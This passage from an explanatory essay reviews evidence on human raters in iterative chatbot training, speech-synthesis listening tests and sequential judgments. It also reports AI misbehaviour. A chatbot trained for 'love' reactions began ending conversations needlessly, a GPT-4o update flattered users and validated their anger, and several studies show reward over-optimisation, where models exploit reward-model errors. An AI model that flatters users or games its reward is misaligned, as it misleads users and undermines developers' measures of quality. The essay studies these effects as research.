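| V9 | +1.7% (0.7 to 2.8) | +1.4% (−3.0 to 6.0) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% (0.9 to 3.3) | +3.8% (0.4 to 7.3) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% (3.5 to 5.5) | +18.2% (15.8 to 20.7) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
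| V12 | +0.05% (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9% (−5.6 to −0.2) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% (1.6 to 2.7) | +19.4% (17.2 to 21.7) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% (6.5 to 11.2) | +11.2% (7.4 to 15.2) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% (−0.1 to 0.9) | +5.0% (4.0 to 6.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

On each measure, seven of the eight versions improved, and six versions improved on both. The three largest increases in depth came from V11, V13 and V14, so the gains did not shrink steadily. A system trained largely on human ratings would probably not have made such gains so late if those ratings had stopped being useful after a few rounds.

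But the gains did not come from the ratings alone, because the chatbot's features and training methods also kept changing. V9 let users request images, which raised breadth by 1.7%, as much as the whole release did. In V10 the chatbot began adding images unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main driver of that version's gain. They also changed the reinforcement learning method, which raised breadth by 1.5% in a separate test. In another test, training on prompts from the latest version's conversations instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6%.

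Engagement is also an unreliable guide to quality. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to attract "love" reactions from users. The most aggressively trained variant received 28% more of them, but it also began to end conversations unnecessarily. Nie and colleagues noticed in their own data that users tend to give a thumbs-up when saying goodbye, which is a likely reason for this kind of behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Live tests had suggested that people liked the update, but the company began to withdraw it three days after its release, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

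A seven-day test may also measure a version while it is still new to users. In month-long trials described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people at first rated an AI that sought a relationship with them 11 percentage points more engaging than one that avoided it. Its rating then fell by 0.17 points per session, while the other's rose by 0.19. At those rates, the advantage would disappear after about 30 sessions. Participants' ratings of the AI's usefulness held steady, so they had not become less responsive in general. Users could habituate in the same way to a chatbot that Meta tunes to be engaging, and short tests against the previous version would miss it.

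### The failure of V12

V12 is the clearest case of a late round that went wrong. The reward model scored it above the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, the highest rate in the series, but users engaged with it less deeply. Nie and colleagues blame over-optimisation, which also appeared in Anthropic's experiment with two reward models.

On internal traffic, the reward model's win rate for V12 fell to 43.7%, so Meta already had evidence of a problem from one of its own measures. The failure could have happened without any change in the judges. But a developer who saw only that further training on human feedback had stopped helping could still easily blame them.

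Nie and colleagues now advise keeping the reward model's win rate below 65%. Their results give this threshold little support, since V11 and V14 both exceeded it and were among the most successful releases. The gap between the two kinds of traffic looks like a better warning sign, because it was 27 points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other version.

### Whether new judgments still helped

Meta's tests of its reward models on four batches of comparisons, dated September to December 2024, provide the most direct evidence on the value of later ratings. Before training on each new batch, the reward model predicted judges' choices in finished conversations only 57.2% of the time for October, 55.7% for November and 61.9% for December. After training on each batch, its accuracy on that batch rose to 72.1%, 72.5% and 74.2%, respectively. For judgments made during live chats, accuracy rose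 from 50–55% to 63–67%.

So the reward model learned a good deal from each batch that it had not learned from the earlier ones, provided that Meta kept the test pairs out of training. The low starting accuracy shows that something had changed between batches, which could be the chatbot, the conversations or the judges' tastes. If the judges' tastes had reversed, training on the new batch should have made predictions on the old ones worse, but the December reward model scored 74.2% on the September batch, slightly above the September model's 72.5%.

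As with Llama 2-Chat, this counts against a strong form of the hypothesis but doesn't rule out a moderate loss of sensitivity. Nie and colleagues report no anchor items, so they did not measure whether the judges had changed.

The researchers did test how much disagreement between judges matters. Three people judged each pair of replies in a sample of user conversations. They then trained separate reward models on only the pairs where all three judges agreed, on every judgment including contradictory ones, and on one randomly chosen judgment per pair. They did this for a model that scores each reply separately and for one that reads both replies together, and tested each against single judgments and against unanimous ones.

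| Training data | Separate scoring: single judgments | Separate scoring: unanimous | Joint reading: single judgments | Joint reading: unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on this sample | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All judgments | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random judgment per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

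Training on single judgments worked about as well as training on unanimous ones, and the choice of test data mattered much more. For the model that scores replies separately, training on unanimous pairs added four points on the unanimous test and none on the single judgments.

Noise in the test labels explains part of this. If a single judgment is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent of the reward model's, a real gain of four points in accuracy shows up as only 1.6 points. Unanimous pairs are probably also easier, so the two tests differ in difficulty as well as noise. Even so, noise at this level harmed the measurement of progress more than the training. If judges became less consistent in later rounds, their ratings might keep improving the reward model while a test based on single judgments showed almost no gain.

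## Repeated training with a simulated judge that never changes

In both of Meta's projects, the judges could have changed while the chatbots improved. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) removed that possibility in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* by using a fixed reward model, which they call the gold model, instead of people for every comparison. Fatigue, boredom and familiarity with good answers could not affect its judgments, yet the gains from later rounds of training still shrank.

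### How the simulation worked

The instructions and the gold model came from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a public set of tools for simulating human feedback. The gold model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on human comparisons, so its preferences should roughly resemble people's.

In each round, a chatbot with 410 million parameters wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. Wolf and colleagues trained a much smaller reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, on those comparisons. They used reinforcement learning to raise the chatbot's score on this reward model. The chatbot never trained directly on the gold model's scores, so those scores could serve as the measure of true quality. The researchers ran four rounds and repeated almost every configuration with eight random seeds.

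They mention no noise added to the labels. Unlike any human judge, a fixed model gives the same pair of answers the same scores every time, however close the answers are, so its noise scale in the Bradley–Terry formula is effectively zero.

Wolf and colleagues varied what each round inherited from the earlier ones:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for training the reward model | Latest round only; all rounds; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds worked best |
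| Score that the chatbot is trained to raise | Latest reward model; average or lowest score across all reward models; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with the smaller reward models; average and lowest scores improved most with the larger ones |
| Starting point for the chatbot | Original chatbot; latest chatbot; a blend of earlier versions | The original was the most reliable |

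KL divergence, measured in nats, shows how far training had moved the chatbot's output probabilities from the original chatbot's. In the first round, true quality collapsed once the chatbot had moved more than about 200 nats, and the gold score became negative. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at that distance, for every method of combining the comparisons. The advantage of keeping all the comparisons was clearest between 50 and 200 nats.

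The chatbot that each round started from also mattered. When each round continued from the latest chatbot, over-optimisation in the early rounds did lasting damage, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A matching series that restarted each round from the original chatbot improved every time. One bad early round can therefore stall a project even if its judge never changes.

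### Why the gains shrank

Over-optimisation fell with each round, and every method did best in the fourth and final round. But for most methods the gains shrank after the third round. Evidence for this slowdown depends heavily on the step from the third round to the fourth, so the experiment can't show whether progress would have stopped or continued more slowly.

In the most successful configuration, the researchers reset the chatbot each round and repeated the same training, so only the reward model could improve between rounds. As its scores came closer to the gold model's, fewer errors remained, so there was less to gain from correcting them.

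The growing dataset may also have contributed to the slowdown. Keeping all comparisons meant training on 1,000 in the first round, 2,000 in the second, 3,000 in the third and 4,000 in the fourth. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, as Anthropic found for its reward models, the third round would add 58% as much accuracy as the second, and the fourth 42%. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because most methods slowed down, including several that kept the dataset the same size.

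A plateau in a project with human judges is therefore poor evidence that the judges have become jaded, since a plateau is likely even if they haven't. But the simulation doesn't show that human judges stay constant, because Wolf and colleagues used a judge that couldn't change. It also doesn't show how much of a plateau in a real project comes from the judges. Human judges often guess on near-ties, which the gold model never does, so a project with human judges who never change might slow down sooner than the simulation did. The models were also tiny by current standards.

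Later rounds of training may not help even if the judge never changes. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse what happens when a chatbot produces the data used to retrain its own reward model. The chatbot drifts towards outputs that the reward model overrates, these outputs come to dominate the new data, and retraining can then reinforce the errors. The standard of true quality stays fixed throughout their analysis. In their small-scale tests, this collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. Wolf and colleagues saw over-optimisation fall instead, so the collapse isn't certain, but it could cause a late failure like that of Meta's V12 without any change in the judges.

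### Running out of useful problems

Training can also slow because the prompts have become too easy. In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models in rounds on mathematics problems. A model attempted each problem several times, and the researchers treated its most common final answer as correct. They paired right attempts with wrong ones for direct preference optimisation. They note that such training tends to level off after several rounds, whether the labels come from people or machines.

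If a model gets every attempt at a problem right, or every attempt wrong, there is no pair of right and wrong answers to learn from. With ten independent attempts per problem, this happens only 0.2% of the time on a problem the model solves half the time, but 60% of the time on one it solves 95% of the time. As the model improves, it solves more problems this reliably, while the hardest ones still yield no pairs. Jiao and colleagues conclude that each round leaves fewer moderately difficult problems, which help most.

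The results fit this explanation. One model reused the same 300,000 problems in every round, and its score on MATH, a test of competition problems, went from 66.7% to 67.8%, 68.6% and then 68.2%. Another received about 160,000 new problems per round and kept improving for five rounds, from 55.0% to 55.9%, 56.6%, 57.0%, 57.4% and 57.8%. But the base models differed, and the second had more room to improve, so the new problems may not account for the whole difference.

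Jiao and colleagues also suggest that label quality levelled off. In their programming experiments, the share of correct machine-generated test cases rose from 62.7% to 66.8% after one round and then stayed there. This plateau limits the judge, but a run of good outputs did not cause it.

More recent work supports the point about difficulty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found almost no learning signal from training on 190 problems that a model had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. According to *Train at Moving Edge* (2026), the most useful prompts are of intermediate difficulty and leave the model uncertain, and different prompts meet this description as the model learns. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that a large fraction of prompts quickly stopped producing varied results during training. In *ImProver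 2* (2026), a model that learned to rewrite mathematical proofs made most of its gains in the first two or three rounds, and the researchers think it had learned the most common and valuable improvements by then.

Most of these studies mark answers as right or wrong, which is simpler than judging a conversation. For chatbots, the equivalent of ten correct attempts is a set of answers that are all about equally good. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) measured preference variance, which is close to zero for prompts with such answers and can't exceed 0.25. Prompts from two public datasets covered almost the whole range, and models trained on the half with higher variance learned faster. *DRIFT* (2025) notes that when models generate their own training pairs over several rounds, the preferred and rejected answers can become too similar for the models to learn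 much from them.

This suggests testing a stalled project by having the same judges rate answers to new, harder prompts. If progress resumes, the old prompts were probably the problem.

### What random errors do to a win rate

None of this rules out noisier judges, and it is possible to work out what extra noise would do. Suppose a new version is truly better in a share p of comparisons, and judges pick the wrong answer at random in a share e of them. The new version wins a comparison if it is better and the judge is right, or if it is worse and the judge is wrong:

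observed win rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

observed win rate − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

Random errors therefore multiply the win rate's distance from 50% by 1 − 2e. If e is 25%, that distance halves, so a true win rate of 60% appears as 55% on average. Detecting the gain then takes about four times as many comparisons. The table applies the earlier sample-size formula to a true win rate of 60%.

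| Share of labels flipped | Observed win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 200 |
| 10% | 58% | 310 |
| 17.5% | 56.5% | 460 |
| 25% | 55% | 780 |
| 35% | 53% | 2,200 |

If judges' error rate rose from 10% to 25% between two equally large improvements, the second would look smaller, with a measured win rate of 55% compared with 58% for the first.

Doubling the noise scale in the Bradley–Terry formula also turns a 60% win rate into 55%, so careless slips and a reduced ability to see differences look the same in close comparisons. Their effects differ when one version is clearly better. A true win rate of 95% falls to 81% if the noise scale doubles, but to 72.5% if judges randomly flip a quarter of their labels, because random slips affect easy comparisons as often as hard ones. Including some easy pairs would help developers tell which kind of noise has increased.

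When judges are noisy, having each person judge a new pair is a more efficient way to measure a win rate than having three people judge each pair and taking the majority view. If each person is wrong 25% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 15.6% of the time. Detecting the 60% win rate then takes about 415 pairs, or more than 1,200 judgments, compared with 780 judgments if each person judges a new pair.

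### Noise and over-optimisation

Noise also affects the training itself. When Dubois and colleagues trained chatbots harder on a reward model learned from human labels, the win rate rose and then fell. They wanted the simulated judges in AlpacaFarm, which they built in 2023, to reproduce this pattern, but when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the labels, the win rate kept rising.

The human labels varied more than the simulated judge's, both between people and at random, so the researchers added each kind of variation separately. They used 13 simulated judges built from different models and prompts, and they flipped 25% of the labels at random. They tested the resulting reward models with best-of-n sampling, in which a chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The flipped labels caused most of the over-optimisation. Without them, the win rate kept rising with n, whether the labels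 came from one judge or 13.

Dubois and colleagues flipped 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels. Over-optimisation first appeared at 25%, and higher rates generally made it worse. The threshold in their set-up could be anywhere between 17.5% and 25%, and it would probably differ with another amount of data or another reward model.

Best-of-n sampling helps explain the effect. An answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. With more answers to choose from, the reward model is more likely to greatly overrate at least one of them, and noisy labels make such errors larger.

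But over-optimisation can occur without noise. Wolf and colleagues saw a severe case in their first round without adding any. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the same experiments with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped, using the same gold model. Selecting answers by the average score of five reward models led to over-optimisation only with the flipped labels. Selecting by the lowest of the five scores prevented it in both cases.

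Human judges may be close to the noise level at which this becomes a problem. Coste and colleagues say annotators typically agree 60–75% of the time. Two judges who make independent random errors at rate e disagree on a fraction 2e(1 − e) of comparisons, so those figures correspond to error rates of about 15% to 28%. AlpacaFarm's threshold falls within that range. A moderate rise in noise during a project could therefore make a previously safe reward model unsafe to optimise against. However, this estimate treats all disagreement as random error, and some of it reflects real differences in taste.

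### Random errors and shared shifts

Dubois and colleagues describe their flips as unbiased because the flips leave the underlying preferences unchanged. As long as judges are wrong less than half the time, the better answer still wins more often, and a developer can recover the right order with enough comparisons. More comparisons don't correct a shift in standards that all the judges share, because every new comparison repeats it.

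AlpacaFarm's human judges preferred the longer answer 62% of the time. Suppose the two answers in each pair were equally good and the judges simply liked length. The standard error would be about 5 percentage points with 100 comparisons and half a point with 10,000. The extra data would give a more precise estimate of 62%, when the correct figure was 50%. A chatbot trained on these preferences would learn to write longer answers, and reinforcement learning on the human labels did increase the average answer from 278 characters to 683. Some of the extra length may have been worthwhile, since longer answers can contain more useful detail.

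Another AlpacaFarm result suggests that a consistent judge with the wrong standard can be worse for training than an inconsistent one with the right standard. Human judges differed from the majority of other judges 35% of the time, while GPT-4 differed from its own majority only 10% of the time. Yet when people compared each chatbot with the same OpenAI model, the one trained on human labels won 55% of the time and the one trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%. The chatbot trained on the pool with flipped labels won only 43%, about the same as the 44% it started with, so heavy noise can still remove the benefit of training when the amount of data is fixed.

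Random errors also don't always average out over several rounds of training. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the win rate of a model trained repeatedly with direct preference optimisation rose from 58.2% to 63.9% with clean labels. With a noise ratio of 0.7, it started at 49.2% and fell to 42.8% by the third round. Errors from one round can carry over into the model that the next round starts from, which is another reason to go back to the original model, as Wolf and colleagues did.

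Their advice to keep all earlier comparisons is harder to apply to human judges. It worked in the simulation partly because the gold model applied the same standard in every round. If people's standards shift, a reward model trained on the combined data learns a mixture of old and new ones. For example, if judges rating on a scale give everything half a point less by the fourth round, the newest outputs will have lower marks than equally good outputs from the first round, and the reward model may learn to penalise features typical of the newer outputs. A general rise in strictness has little effect on pairwise comparisons, but they can still change if a judge starts to care more about, say, accuracy than friendliness.

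## Speech synthesis: older voices lose marks beside newer ones

Speech researchers can check whether listeners' standards change because they can replay old recordings. When new listeners rate a synthetic voice from 2013 beside newer voices, they give it lower marks than it got before. But listeners who hear only good voices also seem to distinguish between them better, whereas the hypothesis predicts a weaker response to gains.

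### The mean opinion score

In a mean opinion score (MOS) test, listeners hear one clip at a time and rate it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). A system's MOS is the average of its ratings. *TTSDS2* (2025), which compares recent speech systems, also uses a paired version in which listeners hear two clips and rate how much more or less natural one sounds than the other on a seven-point scale.

Listeners in an ordinary mean opinion score (MOS) test aren't asked to compare voices, so researchers often quote the score as if it were an absolute measure of quality.

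### Three voices from 2013, heard again

In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) took three systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, part of a long-running series of listening tests for speech systems. They chose the best example of each older technology and asked listeners to rate how natural these systems sounded alongside four modern ones built on neural networks. The older systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013.

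The presence of better voices lowered the older systems' scores and brought them closer together, but did not change their order. One difference between two of the older systems, statistically significant in 2013, was no longer significant, according to Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*.

The old voices may have lost the point because listeners heard them alongside newer ones, or because people got used to better synthetic speech in the nine years between the tests. Later work by the same team favours the first explanation. They ran four experiments for a 2024 paper on the limits of the MOS and found that scores depended on whether a test included better or worse systems, according to *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from ADAPT, the Irish research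 centre where two of the team worked.

### From 187 systems to the best eleven

Cooper and Yamagishi varied which systems were rated together more systematically. They started from a large test in which listeners had rated 187 systems spanning more than a decade, including some recordings of real speech. They ranked the systems by MOS, kept the better half and ran a new test on those alone. They kept halving the set and retesting until 11 systems were left. Each test had new listeners, who heard roughly 180 clips each.

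| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Significant pairs among the top 11 | Rank correlation with the original order of the top 11 | Largest fall in any system's MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 304 | 2 | – | – |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 11 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 17 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 25 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 25 | 0.31 | 1.28 |

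Eleven systems make 55 pairs. The original test found a significant difference in only 2 of them, and the last test in 25.

Marks for the weakest of the 11 fell sharply. One system from 2011 lost 1.28 points and came last. No clip from the top 11 received a 1 in the original test, but many did in the last test. The best voices lost little, and a professional audiobook recording gained 0.15 points. Most ratings were still high, so listeners kept some sense of absolute quality even though they had never heard the bad systems.

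Listeners marked the weaker voices more harshly when they heard them among good ones, which gives some support to the second part of the hypothesis. The results don't support the first part. If hearing good voices had weakened listeners' response to improvements, the number of significant pairs should have fallen, but it did not.

### Why the range matters

Cooper and Yamagishi attribute both results to range-equalizing bias, the tendency of listeners to use the whole scale however good or bad the clips are. Researchers have compared the scale to a rubber ruler that people stretch to fit what they hear.

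The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a more exact account, range-frequency theory, in 1965. It holds that people judge an item partly by where it falls between the worst and best items, and partly by its rank. Tripp and Brown (2016), in *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, write it as

R = (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)

F = (i − 1) / (N − 1)

J = wR + (1 − w)F

S is the item's quality, i is its rank counted from the worst, and N is the number of items. R and F both run from 0 to 1, and w is the weight given to the range. J is the resulting judgment, and 1 + 4J converts it to a mark from 1 to 5.

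Suppose a test has seven voices with qualities of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 90 and 100, and that w is one half. A second test keeps only the best four. The table shows voices A (quality 80) and B (quality 90) in both tests.

| | Wide test: R | Wide test: F | Wide test: mark | Narrow test: R | Narrow test: F | Narrow test: mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.67 | 3.9 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2.7 |
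| B | 0.90 | 0.83 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 3.8 |

A's score falls by 1.3 points even though A hasn't changed, and the gap between A and B grows from 0.5 to 1.2. This example shows both of Cooper and Yamagishi's main results.

The formula also fits the Blizzard re-run, where adding better voices made the old ones harder to separate. If a test has only the voices at 0, 20 and 40, the last two get marks of 3 and 5. If the four better voices are added, the same two get 1.7 and 2.5, and the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.7. So the effect on the gaps depends on whether the poor voices stay in the test. Le Maguer and colleagues added good voices to the old ones, while Cooper and Yamagishi removed the poor ones.

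A project that trains a system in rounds is usually closer to the second case, because new outputs replace old ones. Range-frequency theory then predicts that judges using a scale will spread their marks over the differences that remain. An occasional failure would partly undo this spreading. Adding one voice of quality 0 to the narrow test, for example, would raise A's mark to 3.6 and reduce its gap with B to 0.7.

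Pooling marks from several rounds can reverse the order of two voices. B is better than A, but it gets 3.8 in the narrow test, slightly less than A gets in the wide one.

The evidence for the theory comes mostly from simpler judgments than these. Tripp and Brown had students rate their satisfaction with each of 69 small payments. The average payment was the same for two groups, but one group got mostly payments near the top of the range and the other got mostly payments near the bottom. The first group was more satisfied, at 4.49 against 3.77 on a seven-point scale. Helson's adaptation level predicts no difference if people compare each payment with the average. Range-frequency theory fitted 21 of the 37 students better, and the average-based model fitted the other 16 better. People may differ in how they make these judgments. A judge who fits range-frequency theory would give higher marks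 to a run of mostly good outputs with a few bad ones than to a mostly mediocre run with the same average.

### How much do the extra ratings explain?

The last two tests collected 384 ratings per system and the original only 304, so some of the rise from 2 pairs to 25 might be due to the larger number of ratings rather than to the listeners.

The increase from 304 to 384 ratings per system can't explain much, since it shrinks the smallest detectable gap by only about 11%. The tests with fewer ratings than the original are more informative. With 128 ratings per system, the smallest detectable gap is about one and a half times as large as with 304, yet 11 pairs differed significantly in the 93-system test. In the 46-system test, with 256 ratings per system, 17 pairs did.

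The statistical correction might also have helped. Cooper and Yamagishi used a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test for each pair stricter as the number of pairs grows, but they do not state which pairs they counted. If they counted every pair in a test, a difference had to reach about 4.7 standard errors in the original test, which had 17,391 pairs, but only 3.3 in the last. Together with the extra ratings, that would make the smallest detectable gap 37% smaller in the last test than in the original. In the 93-system test, however, the smallest detectable gap would still have been about 1.4 times as large as in the original.

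So neither the sample size nor the correction explains the first jump, from 2 pairs to 11. But the range may not be the only cause either, because Cooper and Yamagishi did not repeat the 187-system test with their new listeners. That step therefore changed both the listeners and the set of systems they heard. The later steps used the same kind of listener, but ratings per system tripled over the two steps in which the pairs rose from 11 to 25. Only the final step, from 23 systems to 11, kept the number of ratings per system the same, and it added no pairs. Cooper and Yamagishi suggest that listeners had already found every difference they could hear.

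Another problem with the last test is that its 384 ratings per system came from only 24 people, who each rated 16 clips from every system. If one person's ratings of one system have a correlation of just 0.1 after allowing for how lenient that person is overall, the 384 ratings are equivalent to about 154 independent ones. Hearing each voice 16 times may also have taught listeners what to listen for. Five of the eleven systems were natural speech, so some of the 25 pairs may only separate natural from synthetic voices.

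*MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025) found a similar effect in a more controlled test of codecs, programs that compress speech for transmission. Listeners rated each codec alongside a clean recording and a fixed poor example. When the researchers replaced the poor example with a better one, marks fell and the differences between three of the four codecs became clearer, but the two best codecs became harder to separate. Narrowing the range probably helps listeners record differences between good outputs, but the rise from 2 pairs to 25 overstates the benefit.

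Listeners can also record more differences in a narrow test than in a wide one without hearing any better. Stretching the scale would not by itself change the number of significant pairs, because the noise in the marks would stretch along with the gaps. But the scale has only five points, so two voices that both earn a 4 or 5 from nearly everyone in a wide test can get distinct marks in a narrow one.

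### A different order

The order of the top 11 systems also changed. Its rank correlation with the original order fell from 0.83 in the 93-system test to 0.31 in the last test. At first glance, this fits the third part of the hypothesis, that judges become less consistent.

Cooper and Yamagishi note that the original order was uncertain. The two pairs of systems that differed significantly in the original test kept their order and still differed significantly, while all the systems that swapped places had not differed significantly in the original test. Cooper and Yamagishi also doubt the original rank of the system that lost 1.28 points, since it came last among the synthetic voices in the 23-system test too. Sampling error can't explain that drop, because with 304 ratings and a typical spread of one point, the standard error is only 0.06. A difference in taste between the two groups of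 listeners might explain it.

Still, if the original order of the top 11 had been mostly due to chance, the 93-system test shouldn't have reproduced it so well. Perhaps when no voice has obvious faults, listeners judge different things, such as intonation instead of buzzing. But eleven systems provide only weak evidence for this. The 95% interval around 0.31 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.8 and overlaps the interval around 0.83.

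Lechler and Balić saw a similar reversal. When listeners rated one codec at a time, Stablecodec scored below ESC beside the poorer example and above it beside the better one. The researchers reran the test with the poorer example and got the same order, but could not fully explain it. Such a reversal would harm training more than a general fall in marks, because it changes which output the system learns to copy.

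### The decline of Tacotron 2

The published scores of Tacotron 2, a Google speech system, show how the MOS can mislead when people read it as an absolute measure. Shen, Pang and colleagues reported a MOS of 4.53 for it in 2018, against 4.58 for professional recordings. It scored 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study.

Cooper and Yamagishi, who collected these figures, warn that they are not comparable because the listeners, sentences, training data, configuration, vocoder (the part that turns the system's output into sound) and rating-scale steps all differed. They suggest only that the decline may be a sign of range-equalizing bias, as researchers compare Tacotron 2 with ever better systems. The total fall of 1.52 is larger than any drop in their own tests, so some of it probably has other causes.

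If developers tested each new version only against its recent rivals, the MOS could also stay flat while quality rose, much as Meta's win rates against each previous version stayed near 50%.

### Marks that bunch at the top

Recent papers on speech focus less on falling marks than on marks already too close to the maximum to rise much. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Towards Responsible Evaluation for Text-to-Speech*, write that MOS results saturate as synthetic speech improves, and that this ceiling effect hides differences between the best systems. Lechler and Balić found the same with their four good codecs, where ordinary five-point ratings could not separate any codec from the next better one.

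A ceiling on the rating scale can hide gains while failures still show. Suppose a listener's impression of a clip is its true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the form records anything above 5 as a 5. As quality rises from 3 to 4, 5, 6 and 7, the average mark goes from 3.0 to 3.9, 4.6, 4.9 and 5.0. The step from 3 to 4 adds 0.9, while the step from 6 to 7 adds less than 0.1. But if a system that usually produces clips of quality 6 produces one of quality 3, that clip's average mark is 1.9 lower than usual.

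When all the systems in a test are good, listeners spread their marks over more of the scale, but not all of it, which is why high marks still dominated Cooper and Yamagishi's last test.

Listeners can still hear faults in voices with near-perfect marks when they are questioned in other ways. *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation* (Bailly, André and colleagues, 2025) reports that current systems are indistinguishable from human recordings when isolated sentences are rated on a single scale, but that closer comparisons of the same sentence still expose weaknesses. For *Audio Turing Test* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 857 Chinese listeners were asked whether each clip came from a human or a machine, or whether they couldn't tell. With 1 point for "human" and half a point for "unclear", the best of five systems averaged 0.42 and the worst 0.14. However, the test used deliberately difficult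 sentences and the researchers did not collect a MOS for the same clips, so the different question may explain only part of the contrast with the high scores in earlier studies.

Scores can bunch together even without human judges. In *Iterate to Differentiate* (2026), the strong systems' scores on several automatic measures of speech quality fell within a band of about 2%. When scores are that close, errors in the measure can be as large as the real differences between systems.

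*Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning in crowdsourcing* (2024) explains that pairwise comparisons avoid range-equalizing bias because each clip serves as the reference for the other. The win rates in the chatbot studies therefore avoid this bias too, but labels for the strength of a preference still form a scale that judges can stretch. If Meta's judges had stretched those labels to fit the shrinking gaps in quality between Llama 2-Chat's answers, "significantly better" should have stayed common. Its share fell, so either the judges stretched the labels very little or the gaps shrank even more than the labels suggest.

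### Company and history

All these experiments vary which other voices people hear alongside a given voice, but none follows one listener through a series of improving voices. Cooper and Yamagishi let each person take part only once so that one test would not affect another. Lechler and Balić write that listeners' expectations shift with exposure to better systems, but they cite the Blizzard re-run, which did not track anyone's expectations over time.

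The two effects could last for quite different lengths of time. In *Early impressions count* (Zhang, Kemp and Grace, 2026), people sorted 30 numbers, or 30 arcs of a circle, into five ordered categories. The way they used the categories in the first five trials often persisted to the end, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.76. Numbers and arcs are much simpler than voices, and participants could see the running average of each category. But if listeners also settle on a scale within the first few clips, the clips they hear that day may shape their marks more than the months of listening before. A developer could then restore an old standard by putting some old outputs back into the batch, but this would not work if long experience had changed the listeners.

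## Rating items in sequence: how one item affects the next mark

If a run of good outputs makes judges harsher, then within a single session an average item should get a lower mark after several good items than after several poor ones. Researchers have looked for this effect in ratings of essays, faces, ringtones, dives, photographs and search results. Some found lower marks after good items, and others found higher ones.

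A contrast effect moves a mark away from the quality of the preceding items, so an average item gets a lower mark after good ones. An assimilation effect moves the mark towards the preceding items or their marks, so the same item gets a higher one. Both can happen at once, and in one experiment on faces they almost exactly cancelled each other out.

### Faces and ringtones

Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, separated the two effects with an equation that psychologists had first used for judgments of loudness:

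rating = b0 + b1 × quality + b2 × previous rating + b3 × previous quality + error

A positive b2 means the judge's rating moves toward the previous rating (assimilation), and a negative b3 means the judge contrasts the item with the previous one. Twenty-five female students rated 80 photographs of men's faces for attractiveness from 1 to 8, then rated them again in a new order. The researchers measured each face's quality by its average rating from 26 other people. The estimates averaged 1.094 for b1, 0.213 for b2 and −0.226 for b3.

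Suppose an average face follows one that is 2 points better. A typical participant rates the better face 2.19 points above an average one (1.094 × 2). Contrast with the better face's quality lowers the next rating by 0.45 points (0.226 × 2), while assimilation to its high rating raises it by 0.47 (0.213 × 2.19). The average face therefore gets almost the same rating as it would after another average face. A long run of good faces also has almost no effect, because the last face in the run is rated only 0.02 points higher than it would have been on its own.

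The effects don't cancel out when the participant's taste differs from other people's. Someone who gave the better face only an average rating would rate the next face lower by the full 0.45.

In a second experiment, 28 students rated 40 ringtones twice for how agreeable they sounded. Both effects appeared again, at about the same strength.

Drift in a judge's generosity during a session could also explain these numbers. A judge in a generous spell would rate one face above its quality and then do the same for the next. The amount by which the last rating exceeded the last face's quality would then help predict the next rating, even if no face influenced another. This would make b2 positive and b3 negative. With the estimates above, drift alone would give a b3 of about −0.23 (−0.213 × 1.094), very close to what Huang and colleagues found.

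An experiment by Pegors and colleagues (2015), described by Huang and colleagues, gives better evidence for a real contrast effect, because changes in a rater's generosity over time would not produce its results. Participants rated one face's attractiveness, then how dark the next face's hair was, and kept alternating. An attractive face lowered the next attractiveness rating even though the participant had rated only its hair, and the effect grew when the face stayed on screen longer.

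### Essays, photographs and dives

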